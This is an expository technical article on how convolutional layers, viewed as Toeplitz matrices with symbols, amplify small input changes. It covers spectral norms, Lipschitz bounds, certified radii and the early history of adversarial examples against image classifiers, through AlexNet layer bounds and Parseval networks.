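# Spectral and Toeplitz analysis of convolutional layers and adversarial vulnerability

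## How a convolutional layer enlarges or shrinks a small change

A convolutional neural network passes an image or other signal through a chain of simple operations, called layers, and computes a score for each of a fixed set of labels. Its answer is the label with the highest score. Most of the computation happens in convolutional layers, each of which applies the same small array of weights at every position of its input. Apart from an added constant, a convolutional layer is a linear map, and the matrix of that map repeats the same few weights along its diagonals. Such matrices are called Toeplitz matrices, after Otto Toeplitz, and mathematicians knew a great deal about how they stretch vectors long before neural networks existed. Since 2013 researchers have used that knowledge to study why a change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier replace a correct label with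 a wrong one. They want to know how far amplification by the layers explains this vulnerability.

### Adversarial examples

The name "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They started with photographs that AlexNet, a convolutional network, labelled correctly, and used a numerical optimiser to search for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label of their choosing. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the changed photograph is an adversarial example. In the paper's best-known figure, AlexNet labels every altered photograph an ostrich, although each looks like the original. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the average distortion over 64 photographs was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

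The direction of a change can matter much more than its size, and random changes do far less harm than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 that reduced the accuracy of simple classifiers to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them were still classified correctly.

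Tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a weighted sum. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a sum over n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by εmn, whereas random shifts would mostly cancel. With 150,000 inputs, weights of average magnitude 0.01 and shifts of 0.007, the sum grows by 10.5. In the same paper, shifts of 0.007 per value also changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

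### A convolution written as a matrix

The array of weights in a convolutional layer is its kernel, often 3 by 3 for images. The layer lays the kernel over a patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products, which gives one output value. Then the kernel moves along and the layer does the same again. (Strictly this is cross-correlation, since true convolution flips the kernel first, but as Dumoulin and Visin (2016) note in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, the two are interchangeable when training sets the weights.)

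An input can have several channels, such as the red, green and blue of a colour photograph. The layer has a separate kernel for every pair of input and output channels and sums the results over the input channels. The stride is the distance the kernel moves between positions. Padding determines the values the kernel uses where it extends past the edge of the input. Zero padding surrounds the input with zeros, and circular padding uses values from the opposite edge; *MgNet* (2019) lists a mirrored edge as another common option. For an input with i values along an axis, a kernel of width k, a stride of s and p zeros at each end, the output has ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1 values along that axis, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

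Now take a signal of four samples, x1 to x4, and a kernel (a, b, c), with a stride of one and one zero at each end. Each output is a weighted sum of neighbouring inputs, and the four sums together are a multiplication by a matrix:

```
y1     b  c  0  0     x1
y2  =  a  b  c  0  ·  x2
y3     0  a  b  c     x3
y4     0  0  a  b     x4
```

This matrix is Toeplitz because all the entries on each diagonal are equal. Without padding, the first and last rows disappear. A stride of two keeps only the first and third rows. Circular padding puts an a in the top right corner and a c in the bottom left, which makes the matrix circulant.

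Placing an image's rows of pixels end to end turns the image into a single vector. Dumoulin and Visin do this for a 3 by 3 kernel on a 4 by 4 image without padding, and the convolution becomes a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns. Each row contains the same nine weights, shifted, with zeros elsewhere. With zero padding, the matrix is made of Toeplitz blocks in a Toeplitz arrangement, which *Convergence Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022) writes out in full. Several channels give a grid of such matrices, one for each pair of input and output channels.

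Nobody stores these matrices in practice. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 by 3 kernels has only 36,864 weights, but on a grid of 56 by 56 positions its matrix has 200,704 rows and as many columns. That is about 40 billion entries, or 160 gigabytes at four bytes each. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) reports that, for layers of practical size, the matrix does not fit into the memory of a graphics processor and the computation needed to analyse it directly grows with the cube of its size. Toeplitz theory is appealing largely because it lets us derive properties of the large matrix from the small kernel.

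### Singular values and the spectral norm

For any matrix W there is a set of mutually perpendicular input directions v1, v2, and so on, whose images under W are also mutually perpendicular. The factors σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ … by which W multiplies lengths along these directions are its singular values. Split a change δ into components c1, c2, … along the input directions, and the change in the output has squared length

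σ1²c1² + σ2²c2² + …

The squared length of Wδ is at most σ1² times the squared length of δ, with equality when δ points along v1. The largest singular value, σ1, is therefore the largest factor by which W can multiply the Euclidean length of any change, and is called the spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖. The constant that a layer adds to its output does not affect this factor, because it shifts the outputs for the original and the changed input equally.

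In the four-sample example, the kernel (−1, 2, −1) responds to differences between neighbours, and the layer's singular values are 3.62, 2.62, 1.38 and 0.38. The direction of greatest stretch is (0.37, −0.60, 0.60, −0.37), which alternates in sign, and a change along it becomes 3.62 times as long. The direction of least stretch is (0.37, 0.60, 0.60, 0.37), and a change along it shrinks to 0.38 of its length. This layer, with only three weights, therefore produces an output change nearly ten times as large for a rapid ripple as for a smooth bump of the same size. On long signals, the stretch depends almost entirely on frequency, through a function called the symbol of the matrix. The treatment of the edges also affects the stretch, and circular padding raises the largest singular value from 3.62 to exactly 4.

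### From one layer to a whole network

A network is not linear, so it has no singular values of its own. The Lipschitz constant takes the place of the spectral norm. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, define it as the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y, where the bars denote Euclidean length. For a linear layer this is just the spectral norm.

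A network applies an activation function between its linear layers, most often ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers a and b. If both are positive, the distance stays the same. If neither is positive, it becomes zero. If only a is positive, it becomes a, which is at most a − b because b is zero or negative. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so it cannot increase the length of a change either. Its Lipschitz constant is exactly one because a change between two positive inputs keeps its full length.

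Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, has a Lipschitz constant of one if the windows do not overlap. If they overlap, *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) bounds the constant by √n, where n is the largest number of windows that share one input value. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, is linear after training, and its constant is the largest scaling factor. A residual connection adds a block's input back to its output, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) bounds its constant by one plus the block's constant.

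Constants multiply along a chain. If the first layer f1 has constant L1 and the second layer f2 has constant L2, then

‖f2(f1(x)) − f2(f1(y))‖ ≤ L2‖f1(x) − f1(y)‖ ≤ L2L1‖x − y‖.

Add a third layer and the same step brings in L3, and so on to the end. Since ReLU contributes a factor of one, a chain of linear layers with ReLU between them has

L ≤ ‖W1‖ · ‖W2‖ · … · ‖WK‖.

Szegedy and colleagues derived this product bound in the same paper that named adversarial examples, and Scaman and Virmaux knew of no earlier bound for neural networks. The bound grows quickly with depth. For eight layers that each stretch a change by a factor of at most 3, it is 6,561.

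### The certified radius

A bound on L becomes a guarantee about labels once it is set against the scores. Suppose the top score for an input x exceeds the second-highest by a gap M, and add a change δ to x. Let d be the resulting change in the vector of scores, so that ‖d‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. For some rival label to catch up, its score must gain at least M on the top one. Of all the ways to produce that gain, the one with the shortest d lowers the top score by M/2, raises the rival by M/2 and leaves everything else alone. This d has length M/√2. Any change that alters the label therefore satisfies L‖δ‖ ≥ M/√2, and no change shorter than

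M / (√2 · L)

can alter it. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the result in this form. The distance is a certified radius, and *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) adds that nobody who knows only L and the scores can guarantee more. Any upper bound on L may stand in for L itself, at the price of a smaller radius. Once the bound is in hand, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a certificate costs no more than running the network once. It concerns stability only: if the label was wrong to begin with, it stays wrong throughout the radius.

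With a gap of 2 and L = 1, the radius is 1.41. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size can take two values from black to full brightness, or shift all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 0.0036 each, just under one brightness step. With the same gap and L = 1000, the radius is 0.0014. Changing one value by one brightness step is a change of length 0.0039, so the guarantee covers no change that an ordinary image file can store.

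L means little without the gap M, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies both L and M by ten but leaves every label and radius unchanged.

### How loose the product bound can be

Consider two layers that each act on two numbers. The first layer, diag(10, 0.1), multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1. The second layer, diag(0.1, 10), does the opposite. Each has spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100, but together they multiply each number by 1, so the true norm is 1. The bound is just as loose with a ReLU between the layers, since the pair then has the same effect as ReLU alone, whose Lipschitz constant is also 1. Ten such pairs in a row have a product bound of 10²⁰ and a true constant of 1. For a gap of 2, adding even a single pair reduces the certifiable radius from 1.41 to 0.014, although the network is no more fragile than before.

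A layer's spectral norm measures how much it stretches a change in one direction, the one it stretches most. The product of these norms assumes that each layer's most stretched output points in the direction the next layer stretches most. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) argues that these directions will typically not line up, so the product may "grossly overestimate" the true Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux considered an idealised case where each layer has one dominant singular value and the directions are random. Each activation layer then multiplies the overestimate by about π, so the bound for five linear layers is roughly a hundred times too large. They acknowledge that real layers are neither random nor so dominated by one singular value, so this figure is only an illustration, and the overestimate for trained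 networks has to be measured.

ReLU is another source of slack in the product bound. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the bound holds for any activation function with Lipschitz constant 1, so it doesn't use the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a network maps a number x to the pair (x, −x), applies ReLU, and adds the two results. Both linear layers have spectral norm √2, which gives a bound of 2, but the output is |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1. If the activation is instead the absolute value, which also has Lipschitz constant 1, the same weights give 2|x| and the bound is exact.

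Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant L exactly, instead of bounding it, is NP-hard even for two linear layers with a ReLU between them. No efficient general method therefore exists unless P = NP.

Szegedy and colleagues observed that a small upper bound on L rules out adversarial examples within the certified radius, but a large one does not show that any exist. A known adversarial example can, however, show that the network amplifies some changes. If a change of length 0.1 overturns a gap of 2, the radius formula implies that L is at least 14, and the product of the layer norms must be at least as large. This calculation does not show whether a few layers with large norms are responsible or many layers with modest ones, or whether the damaging changes lie along the directions that individual layers stretch most. A network that amplifies nothing can still be easy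 to fool if its gaps are narrow. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.01, the certified radius is only 0.007.

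## Toeplitz matrices and their symbols before neural networks

Every factor in the product bound is the spectral norm of one layer, and for a convolutional layer that norm depends almost entirely on the kernel. The mathematics behind this goes back to 1911, when Otto Toeplitz studied infinite matrices with constant diagonals. The amount such a matrix can stretch a vector is limited exactly when its entries are the Fourier coefficients of a bounded function, called the symbol of the matrix. Basor, Böttcher and Ehrhardt, in *Harold Widom’s work in Toeplitz operators*, find this result implicit in Toeplitz's article. Engineers relied on symbols long before anyone trained a convolutional network, because the covariance matrix of a random signal whose statistics don't change over time is Toeplitz, and its symbol is the signal's power spectrum.

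### The symbol of a kernel

Take a one-dimensional kernel. Let t(0) be the weight it applies to the input directly beneath the output, t(1) the weight for the input one place to the left, t(−1) the weight for the input one place to the right, and so on. The matrix of the layer then has t(j − k) in row j and column k, and its symbol is

f(ω) = Σ t(m) e^(−iωm),

where the sum runs over all the weights. For a kernel (a, b, c) this is a e^(−iω) + b + c e^(iω). The variable ω is a frequency, the angle by which a wave advances from one sample to the next. At ω = 0 the wave is constant. At ω = π it changes sign at every sample, which is the fastest oscillation a sampled signal can hold.

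The formula comes from applying the kernel to an endless wave, x(j) = e^(iωj). The output at position j is Σ t(m) e^(iω(j − m)), which equals f(ω) e^(iωj). So the wave comes out with the same frequency, |f(ω)| times as large and possibly shifted sideways. (Complex waves are shorthand for pairs of sines and cosines. Gray, in *Toeplitz and Circulant Matrices*, uses e^(iωm) in the definition instead, but with real weights this changes no magnitude.)

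The difference kernel (−1, 2, −1) from the four-sample example has the symbol

f(ω) = 2 − e^(−iω) − e^(iω) = 2 − 2cos(ω).

The symbol rises from 0 at ω = 0 to a maximum of 4 at ω = π. A constant signal of ones (ω = 0) gives the output −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. The alternating signal +1, −1, +1, … (ω = π) gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 at each +1 and −4 at each −1.

Apart from a factor of four, the smoothing kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 differs from the difference kernel only in the signs of its outer weights, but it has the opposite effect. Its symbol, (1 + cos(ω))/2, falls from 1 at ω = 0 to 0 at ω = π, so it leaves a constant signal unchanged and removes an alternating one. If an attacker adds a ripple of one brightness step, up at one sample and down at the next, the smoothing kernel erases it, while the difference kernel makes it four times as large.

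### When the edges wrap around

Real signals are finite, and how closely the symbol describes the matrix depends on how their ends are handled. With circular padding, which treats the n samples as points on a circle, the description is exact. A wave fits on the circle if it completes a whole number of cycles, which happens at the frequencies ω = 2πm/n for m = 0, 1, …, n − 1. For such a wave, the values that the kernel takes from the opposite edge continue the wave, so the output is again f(ω) times the input. The wave is therefore an eigenvector of the circulant matrix, with eigenvalue f(2πm/n).

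These n waves are mutually perpendicular, so every change to the input is a sum of them. The layer multiplies each component by its own f(2πm/n). Its singular values are therefore |f(2πm/n)|, the magnitudes of the symbol at n equally spaced frequencies. The waves do not depend on the weights, so all circulant matrices of one size share the same eigenvectors. Araujo (2021), in *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices*, notes that with the fast Fourier transform, multiplying a vector by a circulant matrix takes on the order of n log n steps instead of n².

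Shared eigenvectors also make it easy to see what two layers do in succession, since their symbols simply multiply. The difference kernel followed by the smoothing kernel has the symbol

(2 − 2cos(ω)) · (1 + cos(ω))/2 = sin²(ω),

whose maximum is 1. The separate maxima are 4 and 1, so the product bound gives 4, four times too much, because the frequency that one kernel amplifies most is the one that the other removes. For a chain of single-channel convolutions with circular padding and nothing between them, the slack in the product bound comes entirely from peaks at different frequencies or from peaks that the n sampled frequencies miss. A ReLU between the layers ends this tidy picture, because it turns a pure wave into a mixture of frequencies.

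### A ceiling for zero padding

Zero padding gives a Toeplitz matrix T that is not circulant, and in general there is no closed formula for its eigenvalues. Its spectral norm nevertheless cannot exceed M, the maximum of |f(ω)|. Take any signal x of n samples and continue it with zeros forever in both directions, which leaves its length unchanged. Now convolve this endless signal. The convolution multiplies the component X(ω) at each frequency by f(ω). By Parseval's theorem, the squared length of a signal is the average of the squared magnitudes of its components. Finally, keep the n outputs at the original positions, which are exactly Tx, and discard the rest. Discarding outputs can only shorten the result, so

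‖Tx‖² ≤ (1/2π) ∫ |f(ω)|² |X(ω)|² dω ≤ M² ‖x‖².

Gray proves this bound for Hermitian matrices, which for real weights means symmetric ones. For other matrices he gives only 2M, because he splits the symbol into its real and imaginary parts and bounds each separately. *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues, 2021) cites Gray's lemma for the bound M. The lemma does not give that bound for an asymmetric kernel, but the bound is correct, as the argument above shows. *Optical fibres with memory effects and their quantum communication capacities* (2023) also gives the bound for every size n, and uses Toeplitz matrices to describe how light pulses in a cable disturb later ones.

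M is also the smallest upper bound that holds for all matrix sizes. If the input is n samples of the wave at the frequency where |f| peaks, and the kernel has k weights, then all but k − 1 of the outputs are exactly M times the input in magnitude. The norm is therefore at least M√((n − k + 1)/n), which approaches M as n grows. The norm never decreases as n grows, because each Toeplitz matrix is a corner of the next larger one. For a signal that has a start but no end, the norm is exactly M, which Tu, Boczar and Recht (2017) trace back to Toeplitz in *On the Approximation of Toeplitz Operators for Nonparametric H∞-norm Estimation*.

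A wave that fades towards the edges does better than one that stops abruptly. For the kernel (−1, 2, −1) the most stretched direction is the alternating pattern under a single arch, (−1)^j sin(πj/(n + 1)), and the norm is

2 + 2cos(π/(n + 1)).

This falls short of 4 by about π²/(n + 1)². Tu and colleagues studied the same question in control engineering, where they wanted to estimate an unknown system's peak response from a finite experiment. They proved that the shortfall for a stable system shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², and used a kernel with two positive weights to show that no faster rate holds in general.

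With circular padding, the norm for (−1, 2, −1) depends on whether n is even or odd:

| Samples n | Norm with zero padding | Norm with circular padding |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.618 | 4.000 |
| 5 | 3.732 | 3.618 |
| 6 | 3.802 | 4.000 |
| 7 | 3.848 | 3.802 |
| 55 | 3.997 | 3.997 |
| 56 | 3.997 | 4.000 |

An alternating pattern fits on a circle with an even number of samples. On a circle of five, two neighbours must have the same sign, and none of the five available frequencies equals π, where the symbol peaks. The circular norm is then lower than the zero-padded one, and the same happens at every odd n for this kernel. Computing the norm of a zero-padded layer as if its edges wrapped around can therefore give a number that is too small. The error is 3 per cent at n = 5 and about 0.0001 at n = 55, so it hardly matters for a rough estimate. It does matter in principle for a certified radius, which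 needs a true upper bound, such as the symbol's maximum of 4, which holds at every size.

### Why eigenvalues mislead

For a circulant matrix, the singular values are the magnitudes of the eigenvalues, and it is tempting to carry this over to zero padding. The kernel (1, 0, 0) shows what goes wrong. It moves a signal one place to the right, so its zero-padded matrix on four samples is

```
0  0  0  0
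1  0  0  0
0  1  0  0
0  0  1  0
```

Applying the 4 × 4 shift matrix S four times pushes every sample off the end, so S⁴ = 0. If Sx = λx for some nonzero x, then λ⁴x = S⁴x = 0, so all four eigenvalues are zero. The spectral norm is 1, because a shift never increases a signal's Euclidean norm and preserves it when the last sample is zero. Multiplying the kernel by ten leaves the eigenvalues at zero but raises the spectral norm to 10. Eigenvalues describe the effect of applying the same layer many times, but a network applies each layer only once.

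The eigenvalues are also sensitive to small changes in the matrix. If the zero in the top right corner of the 56-by-56 shift matrix is changed to one millionth, applying the matrix 56 times multiplies every signal by one millionth, so each eigenvalue has magnitude 10^(−6/56), or about 0.78, instead of 0. The singular values barely change, with 55 remaining exactly 1 and the other rising from 0 to one millionth. For reasons like this, Böttcher, Embree and Trefethen (2002), in *Piecewise Continuous Toeplitz Matrices and Operators*, argue for studying the pseudospectra of Toeplitz matrices, meaning the numbers that become eigenvalues after a small change to the matrix, as well as their eigenvalues. Nothing in training forces kernels to be symmetric, so the distinction matters for real layers.

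### How all the singular values are distributed

The maximum of the symbol bounds the largest singular value, and a family of theorems that began with Gábor Szegő describes the other singular values. In 1915 Szegő proved that, for a positive symbol, the ratio of the determinants of successive Toeplitz matrices converges to the geometric mean of the symbol. This implies that when the symbol is real, the eigenvalues of a large Toeplitz matrix are distributed like the values of the symbol.

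The shift shows that no such statement about eigenvalues can hold for every complex symbol, since its symbol has magnitude 1 everywhere and its eigenvalues are all zero. Singular values behave better. According to *Szegö limit theorems for operators with almost periodic diagonals*, Seymour Parter proved the corresponding theorem for a restricted class of symbols and Florin Avram for all bounded ones. Their aim was to explain an observation by Cleve Moler, who had noticed that nearly all the singular values of the matrix with entries 1/(j − k + ½) lie extremely close to π. The symbol of that matrix has magnitude π at almost every frequency. In general, for any continuous test function G that vanishes outside a bounded interval, the Avram–Parter theorem gives

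(1/n) Σ G(σk) → (1/2π) ∫ G(|f(ω)|) dω

as n grows, where σ1 to σn are the singular values. Hon, Mursaleen and Serra-Capizzano (2018), in *A note on the spectral distribution of symmetrized Toeplitz sequences*, credit more general versions to Zamarashkin and Tyrtyshnikov and to Tilli. For a kernel with finitely many weights, the symbol is a finite sum of waves and even the simplest version applies.

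As the signal gets longer, the share of singular values below a given level approaches the share of frequencies at which |f| is below it. The difference kernel's symbol, 2 − 2cos(ω), is below 1 for a third of all frequencies, so on a long signal the kernel shrinks input changes along about a third of its singular directions and enlarges them along the rest. On 56 samples, 18 singular values are below 1, one equals 1 and 37 are above it.

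Gray's proof of Szegő's theorem for symmetric kernels shows why such results hold. A Toeplitz matrix and its circulant counterpart differ only in two corners, and the number of entries in those corners stays the same as n grows, so the effect of the difference on an average over all n eigenvalues shrinks to zero. The eigenvalues of the circulant matrix are evenly spaced samples of the symbol, so averages over them converge to integrals as n grows.

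A few outlying singular values may not show up in an average, however. The zero-padded shift has n − 1 singular values equal to 1 and one equal to 0, although its symbol has magnitude 1 everywhere. So while no singular value can exceed the maximum of |f|, some can fall below its minimum. A zero-padded layer can therefore map a nonzero input to zero even when its symbol has no zero.

### Images and channels

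An image has two frequencies, one for each axis. If t(k, l) is the weight for the input k rows above and l columns to the left of the output, the symbol is

f(ω1, ω2) = Σ t(k, l) e^(−i(ω1k + ω2l)).

The waves are now stripes, whose direction and spacing depend on the two frequencies. With circular padding on an n by n grid, the matrix is doubly block circulant, and its n² singular values are the magnitudes of the symbol on an n by n grid of frequencies. With zero padding, the matrix is doubly block Toeplitz, and the proof of the upper bound still works with a double integral in place of a single one.

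The two-dimensional version of the difference kernel has a 4 in the centre, −1 above, below, left and right, and zeros in the corners. Its symbol is 4 − 2cos(ω1) − 2cos(ω2), which reaches its maximum of 8 for a checkerboard pattern. On a 5 by 5 grid, the true norm is 7.464 with zero padding and 7.236 with circular padding, both exactly twice the one-dimensional values.

Edge positions make up a larger share of an image than of a one-dimensional signal. A kernel of width 3 reaches past the edge at 2 of the 56 positions on a line (4 per cent), while a 3 by 3 kernel does so at 220 of the 3,136 positions on a 56 by 56 grid (7 per cent). On a 7 by 7 grid, a common size near the end of an image classifier, the share is 24 out of 49. The wrapping approximation is therefore likely to be least accurate in the deepest layers.

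With several channels, each pair of input and output channels has its own symbol. These symbols form a matrix F(ω1, ω2) with one row for each output channel and one column for each input channel. When a wave of frequency (ω1, ω2) enters the layer, F(ω1, ω2) multiplies the vector of its amplitudes in the input channels to give its amplitudes in the output channels. For a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels, this matrix is 64 by 64 at each frequency. With circular padding, the singular values of the whole layer are those of the matrices at all frequencies combined, a fact that became the basis of a practical algorithm for trained layers in 2018. With zero padding, the layer's spectral norm is at most the largest spectral norm of F at any frequency.

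Tilli's version of the distribution theorem covers matrix-valued symbols like F. In *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers*, Yi (2020) worked out the case of convolutional layers, with two frequencies and any number of channels, and called F the spectral density matrix. If the singular values of the zero-padded and circular versions are sorted and compared in order, their average difference is at most a constant divided by n. We would expect this if the edges cause the difference, because the share of positions near an edge also shrinks like 1/n.

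Multiple channels can greatly increase how unevenly a layer amplifies changes to its input. If a random change has independent entries of equal variance, the layer multiplies its squared length on average by the mean of the squared singular values, counting a zero for every direction that the layer discards. For a single channel with circular padding, this mean is the sum of the squared weights. The kernel (−1, 2, −1) therefore stretches a typical random change by √6, or about 2.45, and the worst change by at most 4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a single-channel kernel with k weights stretches the worst change at most √k times as much as a typical random one, so the ratio is at most 3 for a 3 by 3 kernel. With c input channels, the limit becomes √(kc), which is 24 for 3 by 3 kernels and 64 channels. A layer that also has 64 output channels reaches this limit if all its weights equal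 one. It stretches a uniform change to every pixel in every channel 576-fold and a typical random change 24-fold.

Szegedy and colleagues found that their adversarial changes to handwritten digits did more damage than noise about 16 times as large. Amplification by one single-channel 3 by 3 layer could not produce so large a difference, but amplification by several channels or layers could.

### Widom's identity

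With circular padding, two convolutions in a row are again a convolution, and its symbol is the product of the two symbols. With zero padding this fails near the edges. Harold Widom's identity, which Virtanen (2022), in *On the product formula for Toeplitz and related operators*, revisits, gives the exact error. For signals that start at position 0 and never end, it reads

T(f) T(g) = T(fg) − H(f) H(g̃).

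Here T(f) is the Toeplitz matrix with symbol f, and g̃(ω) = g(−ω) is the symbol of the mirrored kernel. H(f) is a Hankel matrix, meaning it is constant along each diagonal from top right to bottom left. Its entry in row j and column k is t(j + k + 1), with rows and columns counted from zero.

The Hankel matrices describe what crosses the edge of the signal. Suppose the kernel of g acts first. Some of its weights apply to entries to the right of the output position, so on an endless line it would also produce output at positions −1, −2 and so on, just outside the signal. The weights of f that apply to entries on the left would then bring part of that output back inside. T(fg) includes this contribution, but zero padding removes it by replacing everything outside the signal with zeros before f acts. H(g̃) maps the signal to the output outside it, and H(f) maps that output back inside, so their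 product H(f)H(g̃) is exactly what has to be subtracted from T(fg).

Applying the kernel (−1, 2, −1) twice gives the combined kernel (1, −4, 6, −4, 1), with symbol f² = (2 − 2cos(ω))², so every entry on the main diagonal of T(f²) is 6. The top left entry of T(f)T(f) is 5, because the first row of T(f) is 2, −1, 0, … and 2² + (−1)² = 5. All other entries agree. The only nonzero entry of H(f) is a −1 in its corner, so the edge term is (−1)(−1) = 1, which is the whole difference. In general, if a kernel has r weights on the relevant side, its Hankel matrix is zero outside an r by r corner, however long the signal is.

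A signal with two ends needs a second edge term, for the far end. *On the Inverse and Determinant of Certain Truncated Wiener-Hopf Operators* gives a formula of the same form for continuous signals, with one Hankel product for each end. Virtanen notes that other forms of the identity were in use before Widom made it a tool for studying the determinants of large block Toeplitz matrices.

The identity also shows how much stretch zero padding removes. The conjugate transpose of T(f) is the Toeplitz matrix whose symbol is the complex conjugate of f. Multiply the two, and Widom's identity becomes a statement about lengths:

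‖T(f)x‖² = (1/2π) ∫ |f(ω)|² |X(ω)|² dω − ‖H(f̃)x‖².

The integral is the squared length the output would have on an infinite line, and the last term is the squared length of the part that falls outside the signal, which zero padding discards. For a shift to the left, this term is the square of the first sample. The subtracted term is never negative, so the identity gives a second proof of the upper bound M. Araujo and colleagues extended the identity to doubly block Toeplitz matrices and used it to bound the norm of a layer with several channels.

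## 2013–2018: Large layer norms proposed as the cause of adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues, who named adversarial examples in 2013, also used Fourier analysis to look for their cause. After fooling AlexNet with tiny changes to its input images, they computed an upper bound on how much each of its layers can enlarge a change, and every bound was well above one. Over the next five years, other researchers trained networks whose layers were meant to enlarge changes less. Several of them estimated how much a convolutional layer can enlarge a change using a shortcut that can greatly underestimate it.

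### AlexNet layer by layer

For a layer with stride one, the formula of Szegedy and colleagues gives the largest spectral norm of the symbol F(ω1, ω2) over all frequencies. The same value is an upper bound on the layer's spectral norm under zero padding, for every image size.

A longer stride mixes frequencies. If a layer keeps every second sample, a constant signal and an alternating one both equal +1 at every kept position, so their outputs can add up when a change to the input contains both. On an image, a stride of Δ makes groups of Δ² input frequencies indistinguishable in this way. For each group, the formula places the symbols at those frequencies side by side in one matrix, with Δ² columns for each input channel, and divides the matrix by Δ². The layer's norm is the largest spectral norm among these matrices.

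The divisor should be Δ. A 1 by 1 kernel with weight 1 and a stride of two copies every second pixel in each direction. A change to one of the copied pixels keeps its full length, so the norm is 1, but the formula gives a row of four entries of 1/4, whose norm is 1/2. The error makes no difference at stride one, so only AlexNet's first layer is in doubt.

| Layer | Inputs and outputs | Kernel | Stride | Upper bound |
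|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 to 96 channels | 11 × 11 | 4 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 96 to 256 channels | 5 × 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 256 to 384 channels | 3 × 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 to 384 channels | 3 × 3 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Convolution 5 | 384 to 256 channels | 3 × 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Fully connected 1 | 9,216 to 4,096 values | – | – | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 to 4,096 values | – | – | 4 |
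| Fully connected 3 | 4,096 to 1,000 values | – | – | 4 |

The eight bounds multiply to about 793,000. With a gap of 2 between the top two scores, this product gives a certified radius of less than two millionths, far smaller than any change an image file can store.

Even this product is probably too small to be a true upper bound. If Szegedy and colleagues computed the 2.75 with the divisor they printed, the first layer's norm is 11. They also assumed that max pooling never enlarges a change, but AlexNet's 3 by 3 pooling windows overlap because their stride is two. A single value can therefore be the maximum of four windows, and each of the three pooling layers can double the length of a change. Together, the two corrections multiply the product by 32, to about 25 million. In 2018 Scaman and Virmaux computed a bound of 36 million for AlexNet, which they thought was probably far above the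 true constant.

Estimates from real images are much lower than these bounds. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives an empirical estimate of 0.09 for AlexNet with its ReLUs removed, and an even lower one with them in place. Sampling can miss the worst direction, so these estimates don't refute the large bounds. But the gap is so wide that the bounds alone are very weak evidence about how AlexNet fails.

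### What Szegedy and colleagues claimed

Szegedy et al. (2013) wrote that the instability of a network "can be explained by inspecting" the Lipschitz constants of its layers, and that instabilities can appear as early as the first convolutional layer. An attacker controls that layer's input directly and, on a large image, can choose a change that the layer amplifies by a factor close to its norm, at least before the ReLU. A later layer may never receive the change it would amplify most.

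They called the bounds consistent with the adversarial examples they had found, but added that "large bounds do not automatically translate into existence of adversarial examples". Balan, Singh and Zou (2017), in *Lipschitz Properties for Deep Convolutional Networks*, read them as attributing AlexNet's instability only partly to its large bound, which seems a fair reading.

Szegedy and colleagues also said that the bounds do not explain why adversarial examples carry over from one network to another. They had split the MNIST training digits in half and trained small networks on each half. When they took adversarial digits made for one network and enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, a differently shaped network trained on the same half misclassified 98 per cent of them. A network trained on the other half misclassified 43 per cent, against under 3 per cent for random noise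 of the same size. A layer norm limits how much one network amplifies a change, which does not explain why networks with different weights share the directions that fool them.

Szegedy and colleagues ended the section by proposing to penalise each layer's bound during training. They suggested that this might improve accuracy on new data, but did not test it.

Balan and colleagues showed that accounting for the frequencies each filter responds to can make a Lipschitz bound much tighter. In one example, a three-layer network of fixed wavelet filters with 40 outputs, bounding each output separately and combining the results gives a bound of √40, or about 6.3, for the whole network. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, because the filters respond to different frequency bands and their squared responses add up to at most 1 at every frequency.

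### Parseval networks

The first serious attempt to build a defence on this idea came from Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*. They wanted every hidden layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most one, and tried to get there by keeping the rows of each weight matrix W perpendicular to each other and of length one. All the singular values of such a matrix equal one. For a matrix with at least as many columns as rows, the penalty is

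(β/2) ‖WWᵀ − I‖²,

where Wᵀ is the transpose of W, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength. Minimising the penalty fully after every training step would be expensive, so they take one small step towards its minimum:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

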